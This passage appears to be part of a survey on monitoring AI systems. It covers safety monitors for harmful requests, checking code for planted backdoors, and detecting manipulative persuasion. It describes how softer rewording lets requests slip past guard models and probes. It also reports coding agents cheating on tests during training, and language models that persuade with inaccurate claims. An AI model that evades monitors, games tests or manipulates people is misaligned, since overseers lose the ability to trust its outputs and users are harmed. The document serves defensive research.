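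None of these figures measures recall on real misuse, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contains. The red-teaming results also depend on who is attacking. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions) for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic now thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which fits the cryptographers' result about filters weaker than the model they guard.

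### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes check only the request. The table compares the researchers' chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model instructed to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
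| Recall on short, plain attack requests | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Recall on attacks hidden in very long prompts | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Recall on conversations that turn harmful gradually | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Recall on known jailbreaks | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Recall on new disguises written by a model | 57.5% | 79.4% |
| False positive rate on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positive rate on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |

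The probe does about as well as the large model on familiar material but much worse on requests disguised in new ways. Sending the least certain requests, roughly 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

Long prompts were the main engineering problem. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 50 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code barely changes the average. Such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, which reduced the misses to 3%. Keeping the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more harmless passages that might score highly. One variant flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

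Google has put probes of this kind into use. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them.

### The requests a producer would answer

All these figures count every harmful request equally, including those that the producer would refuse without any monitor. Suppose the producer would refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answer the other 100. One monitor flags 880 of the refused requests and 20 of the answered ones, so its recall is 90%. Another flags 540 of the refused requests and 60 of the answered ones, for a recall of 60%. The second monitor lets through 40 harmful answers and the first lets through 80, even though the first has the higher recall.

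Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often real monitors resemble the first one. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and had a model rewrite each into blunt, direct and indirect versions, which differed only in how openly they stated the same aim. Two other models and a sample of human judgments confirmed this, although people had some trouble telling the blunt versions from the direct ones.

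Karne then gave every version to Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, eight times, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Although an indirect request may also be milder, two graders who compared the answers with the original request both found harmful content for 86% of the 344 requests that the model refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one.

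Seven monitors read the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests. Four are guard models that read text. The other three read Gemma's activations. Two of these are probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares the activations with typical ones for harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the monitors' results on the indirect versions, and the last column covers the 344 requests just mentioned.

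| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

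Llama Guard 3 flagged roughly 94 of the 647 indirect requests, and Gemma would have refused about 80 of those anyway. It flagged 94% of the blunt versions, so a test using only plainly worded requests would have made it look excellent. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.91 is similarly misleading, because the probe caught about a fifth of the requests that mattered. Even with a false positive rate of 10%, the guard models still missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average.

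The main results also held for a second producer, Qwen3-32B. However, all the requests were single messages in English, and none of the monitors saw the replies. A monitor that reads the reply might catch many of these cases, because an indirect question can get an explicit answer.

### Why stacking monitors helped so little

Companies often run several monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The best pair in Karne's study reduced the misses from 153 to 108, but its combined false positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. Karne also held pairs to a combined rate of 1%, which requires a stricter threshold for each monitor. Under that limit, no pair outperformed the best single monitor when a flag from either member counted. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped for one pair out of 21. All seven monitors together missed 184, more than gpt-oss-safeguard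 did alone.

The monitors overlap because they treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, as the producer does when deciding whether to refuse. Karne found a direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Softer wording made a request look much less harmful along this direction, so a probe that relies on the same signal misses the request too. Anthropic has argued that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. That may be true for some attacks, but in this case ordinary rewording was enough to shift the representations.

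Karne also computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added that change to the activations for indirect requests without altering the text. This raised the share of requests the guard flagged, among those that Gemma answers, from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size made no difference, while a change computed entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is one experiment on one guard, but the result is hard to explain if the guard responds mainly to what a person is asking for.

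Cunningham and colleagues had better results from combining monitors. Their probe and text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did, and together they stopped more attacks than either could alone. The two findings are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues trained both monitors for one narrow set of dangers and tested them on deliberate jailbreaks, whereas Karne mostly used general-purpose monitors on politely worded requests. A probe and a text classifier can also make more independent errors than two similar classifiers do and still have errors that overlap a good deal.

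### What retraining gained and cost

If wording misleads a guard, its developers can train it on examples where wording doesn't predict the label. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests.

| Training examples | Recall on indirect requests the producer answers | False positives on harmless indirect requests | False positives on harmless requests with alarming words |
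|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The third version catches nearly everything, but its training data had indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings mostly fixed this. The remaining problem was harmless requests with alarming words, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. Adding harmless examples with such words halved those errors, helped by a penalty for changing the guard's original scores on harmless text. The added examples also lowered recall from 36% to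 23% on unfamiliar requests that use persuasion, though the original guard's recall was only 8%.

Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding to the training data 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from a public test of excessive refusal. Average recall on 24 unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, the same as before any retraining. Many of the added requests were indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request is harmless.

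The results are encouraging for small monitors: a guard model with eight billion parameters and suitable training caught 89% of the 197 requests that mattered. The off-the-shelf gpt-oss-safeguard, with 120 billion parameters, caught 55%, though that figure is for the full set of requests. However, the smaller guard was trained on the kind of rewording used in the test, and an attacker could use a different kind.

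### Comparing a monitor with the producer's own refusals

A producer's refusals are already a kind of monitor, since they stop some harmful requests and some harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues used these refusals as a baseline. Across 15 open models, they compared 38 monitors that detect harm from a model's activations, using 2,248 requests whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, then counted how many harmful requests each monitor caught.

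The result depended on where the monitor read the activations. At the end of the request, Latent Guard caught only 23%, and a well-trained probe caught about 32%, the same share as the model's refusals did. Just before the first word of the reply, Latent Guard caught 44%. By then, the activations also contain the model's decision about whether to refuse, so the higher figure may not be a real improvement.

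To separate the two signals, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. A monitor that measures only the request should score it similarly in both models, while one that follows the producer's decision should score it higher in the model that refuses. Late readings followed the decision strongly, and early readings hardly did. Of the 38 methods, all those that clearly beat the refusals were closely tied to the decision. No method independent of the decision beat the refusals by more than about 3 percentage points.

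A late reading can still improve monitoring by detecting that a model came close to refusing. But much of the apparent improvement came from how the study counted refusals. A program searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as an answer. When reviewers examined 135 of these supposed answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, cleaned-up answers or refusals in different words, so the monitor was often credited with catching harmless replies.

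Llama Guard 3, a separate model without access to the producer's activations, caught 40%, including 19% of the requests counted as answered. That is a good result for a guard that came last in Karne's study. The two studies used different requests, false positive rates and definitions of an answer, so a guard's rank in one is weak evidence of how well it will do elsewhere.

An operator can run Karne's test on its own producer by sampling several replies to each harmful request, having a judge decide which ones comply, and measuring the monitor's recall on those requests alone. Karne estimates that this takes a few thousand samples. The judge has to read the replies instead of searching them for stock phrases. People should check some of its decisions, because telling a useful answer from an evasive one can require the expert knowledge that the monitor lacks.

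## Checking code for planted backdoors

A developer asks a coding agent to add password resets to a website. The developer might then want to know whether the resets work, whether a mistake lets a stranger reset somebody else's password, and whether the agent, or a person steering it, put in such a weakness on purpose. The same few hundred lines of code contain the evidence for all three, but some of these checks are much harder than others.

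### Three checks on the same code

| | Does the code do the task? | Does it contain an accidental flaw? | Does it contain a planted backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a bad output have a short witness? | Yes, a test that the code fails | Yes, an input that triggers the flaw, but someone has to find it | Yes, but the attacker will have chosen an input that nobody is likely to try |
| Is the harm visible in the text? | Partly, since the code doesn't state what the user wanted | Usually, though the relevant lines may be spread over several files | The lines are somewhere in the program, but their purpose may not be obvious |
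| Does the checker need knowledge it lacks? | It needs to know what the user wants, which the operator can partly supply | It needs to know about security and about the rest of the program | It also needs to know what the program has good reason to do |
| Is anyone hiding it? | Usually not, though some agents cheat on tests | No | Yes |

In each column, a clean result is a claim that something is absent. Passing a hundred tests doesn't prove that the password resets always work. This uncertainty matters less for ordinary bugs, because developers can test the situations users are likely to meet, and a bug that survives will probably annoy few people.

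Security flaws are worse because attackers look for the unlikely situations that trigger them. Even flaws that nobody hid can go unnoticed for decades. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

### A fault on one value in 2^64

Suppose a program behaves correctly unless it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 possible numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so a tester that tries a billion a second would need about 585 years to cover them all. After a year without a failure, it would have covered 0.17% of them. But anyone who knows the number can confirm the fault with a single run.

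A thousand machines would cut the 585 years to about seven months. If the number had 128 bits, the same machines would need about 10^19 years, but confirming the fault would still take one run.

Reading the code is more promising than trying inputs, because the code must test for the number somehow. In a short program, a monitor may immediately notice that one value triggers odd behaviour. A large program makes thousands of comparisons with fixed values, nearly all of them legitimate, and the monitor has to work out what each is for.

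No method of reading code works on every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result about halting to any question about what a program does, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. But a developer can reject code that is too complicated to follow, as Christiano argued about halting. For some code, a formal proof can rule out a specified kind of misbehaviour.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

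OpenAI has an automated reviewer for code written by people and by Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviewer works and what happened when engineers started using it. The reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. It looks for any serious bug, whether or not someone planted it.

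Developers tend to switch off a reviewer that wastes their time, so OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. The aim is for the reviewer to make the comments that give the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

and a comment with a negative value isn't worth making.

Suppose a bug would create ten hours of work if it reached users, checking the comment takes half an hour, and the trust lost through a false alarm does as much harm as losing another hour. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 14% chance of being right. For a trivial fault that would create only 36 minutes of work, the chance has to be above 94%. For a backdoor that would create 10,000 hours of work, one chance in 6,000 is enough.

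A reviewer that followed the rule literally would therefore flag code even when a backdoor was very unlikely. Nearly all of these reports would be wrong, and developers would soon stop reading the comments. OpenAI's preference for precision makes sense for everyday bugs, but a reviewer tuned this way will probably not report a possible backdoor when the evidence is uncertain. An operator worried about backdoors could send those uncertain cases to a stronger checker instead of to the developer.

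Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further. The repository helps in checking code much as a source document helps in checking a factual claim. For example, whether a new function that deletes a file is safe may depend on whether another file checks who is asking.

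The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages don't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or change harmless code as a precaution. The difference might mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging machine-written code, or that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but concede that they have no clean way to measure this directly.

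They also tested how much computation the reviewer needs. They gave GPT-5.1-Codex progressively smaller token budgets to find problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It still found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens that Codex had used to write the code. A bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

As the budget shrank, however, recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suspect that the two kinds differ in how hard they are to verify. Another possibility is that Codex had already avoided the mistakes it can easily detect.

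The result is evidence that checking can take few resources, but only indirect evidence that a small model could do it. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the reviewer had a strong model's knowledge even though it used few resources. A similar model had also already noticed every problem in the test, whereas an adversary would try to plant one that such models miss.

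### Confirming what a reviewer reports

In a talk of the same name, Trębacz describes how hard it can be to tell whether a review comment is right. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to judge the comments, and they still struggled when the code wasn't their own. Even with her own code, Trębacz more than once thought a comment was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that it was right. So the claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out holds best when the report includes an input that makes the program fail, and a comment in words may not include one.

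Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, applies this to AI agents that look for security flaws. Asking a model whether a flaw is real produced many false positives, so the agent has to supply evidence that an ordinary program can check. For example, a tester puts a hard-to-guess string where no outsider should be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, the flaw is real, but there may still be a flaw if it returns nothing.

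Trębacz says that people have started to treat a clean review as a sign that code is safe to deploy, though she doesn't think this has caused much trouble so far. The mistake is easy to make because nothing bad happens after most clean reviews. But backdoors are rare, so that would be true even if the reviewer missed every one.

### When tests stand in for the user

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that checking a coding agent's work has become harder than producing it. Agents can now produce a plausible solution to a complicated task fairly easily, but tests, scoring rubrics and judge models only approximate what the user wants. Users leave many requirements unstated, and often notice one only when they see a program that doesn't meet it.

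The Qwen Team turns real changes on GitHub into training tasks with tests. Some of the instructions are a few words long or refer to private Slack discussions that the agent can't read. Some tests check behaviour unrelated to the task. Others require the program to reproduce a typing error, so a correct solution would fail.

To filter out such tasks, the team built a judge that can explore the repository and run commands, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. In one version, its F1 score was 94 out of 100 on whether the instructions were clear, but only 75 on whether the tests matched them. Giving the judge worked examples and a correct solution raised the second score to 81. Deciding whether tests cover the task is therefore hard even with a correct solution available.

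Training makes the problem worse, because an agent rewarded for passing tests will learn whatever passes them, including cheating. During training, runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. After the Qwen Team added its quality judge and a monitor that reads the agent's actions as well as its final code, the rate of tasks solved by cheating on three versions of a standard programming benchmark fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

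The sum of the two rates fell from about 69% to 61%. A developer who looked only at test results would have thought the agent had got worse.

OpenAI's results and the Qwen Team's argument conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI mostly shows that a reviewer can find particular bugs with little effort, which only requires showing that a flaw exists. The Qwen Team is concerned with whether a program does everything the user wants, which is much closer to showing that no flaw exists. Checking for a planted backdoor is the second kind of problem. Someone who asks for a password reset feature won't think to add that no secret number should unlock every account, so tests based on the request won't cover it.

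The claim that checking has become harder in general is somewhat exaggerated. A failed test still shows that a program is broken, and the Qwen Team's own monitor stopped nearly all of the cheating it was built to detect. The argument applies most strongly when a producer trains against a checker for a long time, or when an adversary can try many versions of its code against the checker.

### How well models find accidental flaws

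Small models find flaws surprisingly well when they are given the relevant files. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 real flaws in widely used software. For each flaw, the models received the one to seven files containing it, typically about 900 lines in all, but no description of the problem. A report counted only if it correctly identified the flaw's code, cause, attack and consequence. Each model made four passes. The table shows the five models of known size and the best of the other five.

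| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Flaws found, of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 40 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 52 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | undisclosed | undisclosed | 65 |

Larger models tend to find more flaws, but not always. The programming language made a larger difference. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript and 31% of those in C, which much of the internet's basic infrastructure is written in. Every model missed the same eleven flaws, nine of which were in C.

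On average, a single pass found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. Combining monitors therefore helped more here than it did with Karne's guard models, probably because the guards all relied on blunt wording, while the flaws a model finds in a long file vary from pass to pass.

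The models produced about four separate reports for every listed flaw they found. Nobody checked the other three, so some may describe real flaws that aren't on the list. The benchmark has no clean files, so it can't be used to measure a false positive rate. Its selection of flaws also favours AI, because an AI system had found every one of them. That system belongs to AISLE, Fort's company, which also built the benchmark.

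Much of the difficulty is in finding the right file. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models an entire repository and only a general kind of weakness to look for, such as poor handling of untrusted input. The models had to name the files that programmers later changed to fix the flaw. The best model had an F1 score of 0.229 out of 1. For 38.4% of the 500 flaws, no model named a correct file.

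The scoring is fairly strict. A typical fix changes three files, and a model that names just one of them scores 0.5 for that flaw. The models could also run only 15 commands, which is few for a large repository. Even so, the best model's score of 0.229 means that it usually missed the right files or listed them among many wrong ones.

Priyanshu and colleagues also gave the models the fixed version of each repository, for which the right answer was to report nothing. Models that were good at finding flawed files often named files in these versions too. A few of these reports may be correct, because a repository can still have other flaws after one is fixed.

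Several other studies find high false positive rates. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested models on single functions and found that leading general models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of the functions overall. A specialised model, which the paper presents as the better alternative, wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless functions, and its other scores imply that it caught about 84% of the flawed ones. At those rates, in a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, the specialised model would flag about eight of the flawed functions and 969 of the others.

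Evidence is mixed on whether larger models make fewer such errors. In *SAGE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapted design outperformed a standard 34-billion-parameter model. Fort gave more than 25 models a short program that seems to pass a user's text into a database query but discards that text. A small open model with 3.6 billion active parameters correctly classified the code as safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every GPT-4.1 model did not.

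The models' ranking changed again on the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. One small model reconstructed the whole problem from the relevant code, while another, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, labeled the code robust. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Claude did best and the Qwen models did worst, but every model missed the same flaw in a WordPress-style plugin.

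Given these results, an operator can't assume that a model that finds one kind of flaw will find another. The cheap models are good enough to run widely, as long as something else sorts through their reports.

### Looking for backdoors that someone planted

Planted flaws are harder to study because researchers have few real examples and have to make their own. In an early attempt at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The programmers could test their bugs against a model critic, and OpenAI asked them to use ones that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

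Critic models still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. McAleese and colleagues then trained models of several sizes only to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. The small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size.

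These were bugs in short answers, and the programmers who inserted them weren't trying to break into anything. The software company Quesma built a test closer to finding planted backdoors. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to several open-source server programs and compiled them into machine code, which is what users run. AI agents got the compiled program and standard tools for analysing it, but not the source code. They had to say whether the program had a backdoor and, in most tasks, where it was.

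The backdoors were deliberately simple, and a skilled person could find them fairly easily. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives the share that each model found. Two other pages, *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative* and *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, give results for tests on Sozu, a clean program that spreads web traffic over several servers. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku is its smallest and cheapest line, and Opus ranks above Sonnet.

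| Model | Backdoors found | Correct on first clean test | Correct on second clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 100% | 100% |

Of the three 4.5-generation models, the largest found more than three times as many backdoors as the smallest. Haiku reported no false backdoors on the clean tests, but a model that rarely reports backdoors will make few false reports anyway. On the second test, Haiku took a minute and cost $0.11, while Opus 4.6 took 43 minutes and cost $3.98.

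Detection depended on the amount of reasoning as well as the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors on its ordinary setting and 46% on its highest, with no false alarms. A small monitor is cheaper partly because it reasons for less time, which seems to reduce recall considerably on this task. Newer models probably find more, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

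The models that Grabowski and colleagues tested raised false alarms in 28% of tests on clean programs. The researchers think a practical detector would need a rate below 0.001%, because almost all software is clean. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, an operator would have to run the detector on about 300,000 clean programs without a single false alarm. GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms, but it was tested on far too few programs to establish such a low rate.

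In one particularly discouraging failure, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that Grabowski and colleagues had planted in a network program. The backdoor made the program run any command contained in a certain kind of message. The model found the exact function and recognized that it ran commands, but treated this as the program's normal way of running scripts and didn't check where the commands came from. It had nearly all the evidence needed to identify the backdoor, and sending the program a single message of that kind would have confirmed it.

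Detection works much better when malicious code looks out of place. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses a language model to screen every pull request for malicious changes. The company reports that the screening caught every malicious change linked to known compromises of packages on npm, a large public collection of JavaScript code. On a curated set of several hundred pull requests, its balanced accuracy was above 93.5%, so it caught at least 87% of the malicious ones.

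Datadog also gives a false positive rate of 0.03%. That figure can't come from a few hundred pull requests, because one false alarm in 900 would be 0.11%, so it presumably includes some of the months of ordinary use. If the rate holds in ordinary use, people could investigate every flag. But the known compromises are attacks that somebody has already recognised, and Datadog used examples to tune its instructions and its list of safe patterns. An attacker who expects such a screen would write something less conspicuous.

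### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented planted backdoor in widely used software was in XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. Many Linux systems include it, and on some of them the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of it. The backdoor let an attacker run any command on those systems without logging in.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs the events. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent XZ Utils a harmless first contribution in October 2021 and many useful ones later. The only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was running the project as an unpaid hobby and had said that his mental health limited what he could do. Several accounts, probably fake, pressed him to hand over more control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly.

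Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and released a version containing it the next day. The public warning came on 29 March, 35 days after the backdoor went in. By then, test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems, included the backdoor, but few people were running it on ordinary systems yet.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor by tracing the symptoms it caused, after code review had failed to reveal it. He noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time, and he had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for faulty use of memory. In his warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He also points out that he is not a security researcher.

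Other people had seen some of the same symptoms. Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat's systems on 4 March, 25 days before the warning. The errors looked like an ordinary bug, and five days later Jia Tan released a new version that dealt with them. As with Claude Opus 4.6, having part of the evidence wasn't enough without a reason to suspect its source.

The XZ Utils backdoor is only moderate evidence that careful review doesn't work. Hardly anyone was reviewing the project, and a capable AI reviewer with access to everything in the release might have flagged a problem. The case is better evidence that running code and observing its behavior works, since someone who didn't know where to look noticed the slow logins. But this method helps only when a backdoor has side effects, and this one had them because Jia Tan made mistakes. The accidental bug in OpenBSD had no such side effects and lasted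 27 years.

Some of the warning signs were outside the code. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, use language models to examine how a project is run, including whether anyone gained unusual access and whether enough people take part in reviews. They applied the method to 66 important Debian packages. A high score doesn't mean that a package has a backdoor, since many honest projects depend on one volunteer. But the method needs no witness, and an operator can use the scores to decide which code should get the more demanding check.

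Freund's discovery adds one to the number of backdoors found, but nobody knows how many have gone undetected. The share of planted backdoors that code review catches, whether by people or models, is therefore unknown.

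## Checking for manipulative persuasion

A backdoor is somewhere in the program being checked, but the harm in manipulation lies in a message's effect on its reader, who isn't part of the output. Suppose a sales assistant tells a customer hesitating over a phone contract: "Most people in your position choose the premium plan. Prices have gone up every January for three years." Both sentences may be true. But the assistant may have left out that half of those people cancel within two months, and it may have mentioned the price rises because the customer had just admitted to worrying about money.

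The answers to the four questions are discouraging for manipulative persuasion. A short piece of evidence can show that a deadline was invented, but nothing similar exists for the message about the phone contract, because there is no agreed test that it fails. A monitor can see the message's words but not their purpose or effect. To judge those, it would need to know what the message leaves out and something about the customer. Anyone who sets out to manipulate someone also has a reason to hide it.

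A reviewer who checks a message for manipulation may also be persuaded by it, just as the victim may be. Checking code for a backdoor carries no equivalent risk, because reading the code doesn't let the attacker in.

### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, which the other person can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

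They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to manipulate, which is wrong even if it has no effect on the reader. Outcome harm occurs only if the reader's beliefs or actions change in a way that is bad for them. A monitor that reads messages can look for process harm but not outcome harm, because outcome harm happens later and the monitor can't see the reader.

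*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation in a way that puts more weight on hidden aims. In its example, a lonely user asks a chatbot for help, and the chatbot offers to be the one place the user can come to. This is manipulation if the operator has told the chatbot to make people dependent on it. A similar offer from an assistant with no such instructions might be clumsy kindness. The operator can give the monitor the chatbot's instructions, which would often show whether the offer is manipulative, but an operator who wrote manipulative instructions has little reason to share them.

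### How far people agree

If people can't agree on which messages are manipulative, no monitor can score well against their labels. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Five students who labelled conversations among several people for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.43. They found shaming and anger fairly easy to label but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

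Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, trained and tested twelve students, then had three of them label each dialogue from a set of web videos. Agreement between labellers (kappa) was 0.52. All three labellers agreed on 3,355 of the 5,000 dialogues in the final collection, so they disagreed on about a third, even after the researchers had discarded low-quality labels.

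Agreement can be much worse on difficult cases. Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a few borderline replies and compared their labels with laypeople's. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was −0.05, no better than chance. The experts' agreement with a language model was slightly higher but still very low, at 0.15.

### Checking the claims

The simplest check ignores manipulation and tests only whether the message is true, using the methods for factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much this would catch. The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. A control group had no such conversation. Everyone rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The researchers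 then used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims the models had made. On a sample, its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The methods that made the models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

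| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

A fact-checker would therefore find many false claims in the most persuasive conversations, but those claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, whether or not they were true. A monitor that deleted every false claim from the most persuasive conversations would still leave more than 15 accurate ones, over three times as many as in an average conversation, so most of the effect might well survive.

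It is also unclear whether what remained would be manipulation. Rational persuasion is supposed to work by giving people facts, and a one-sided selection of facts is normal in politics. A fact-checker can't determine when the selection becomes misleading, because that depends on what the message omits.

The model producing the persuasive text doesn't have to be large either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among replies from a model with only eight billion parameters. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of an earlier version of GPT-4o.

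### Looking for named tactics

A monitor can instead search for particular tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight of them, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. On clear examples labelled by experts, the model caught 93.8% of the tactics and was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it matched laypeople's labels only 57.3% of the time. Some of that drop reflects disagreement among people rather than mistakes by the model.

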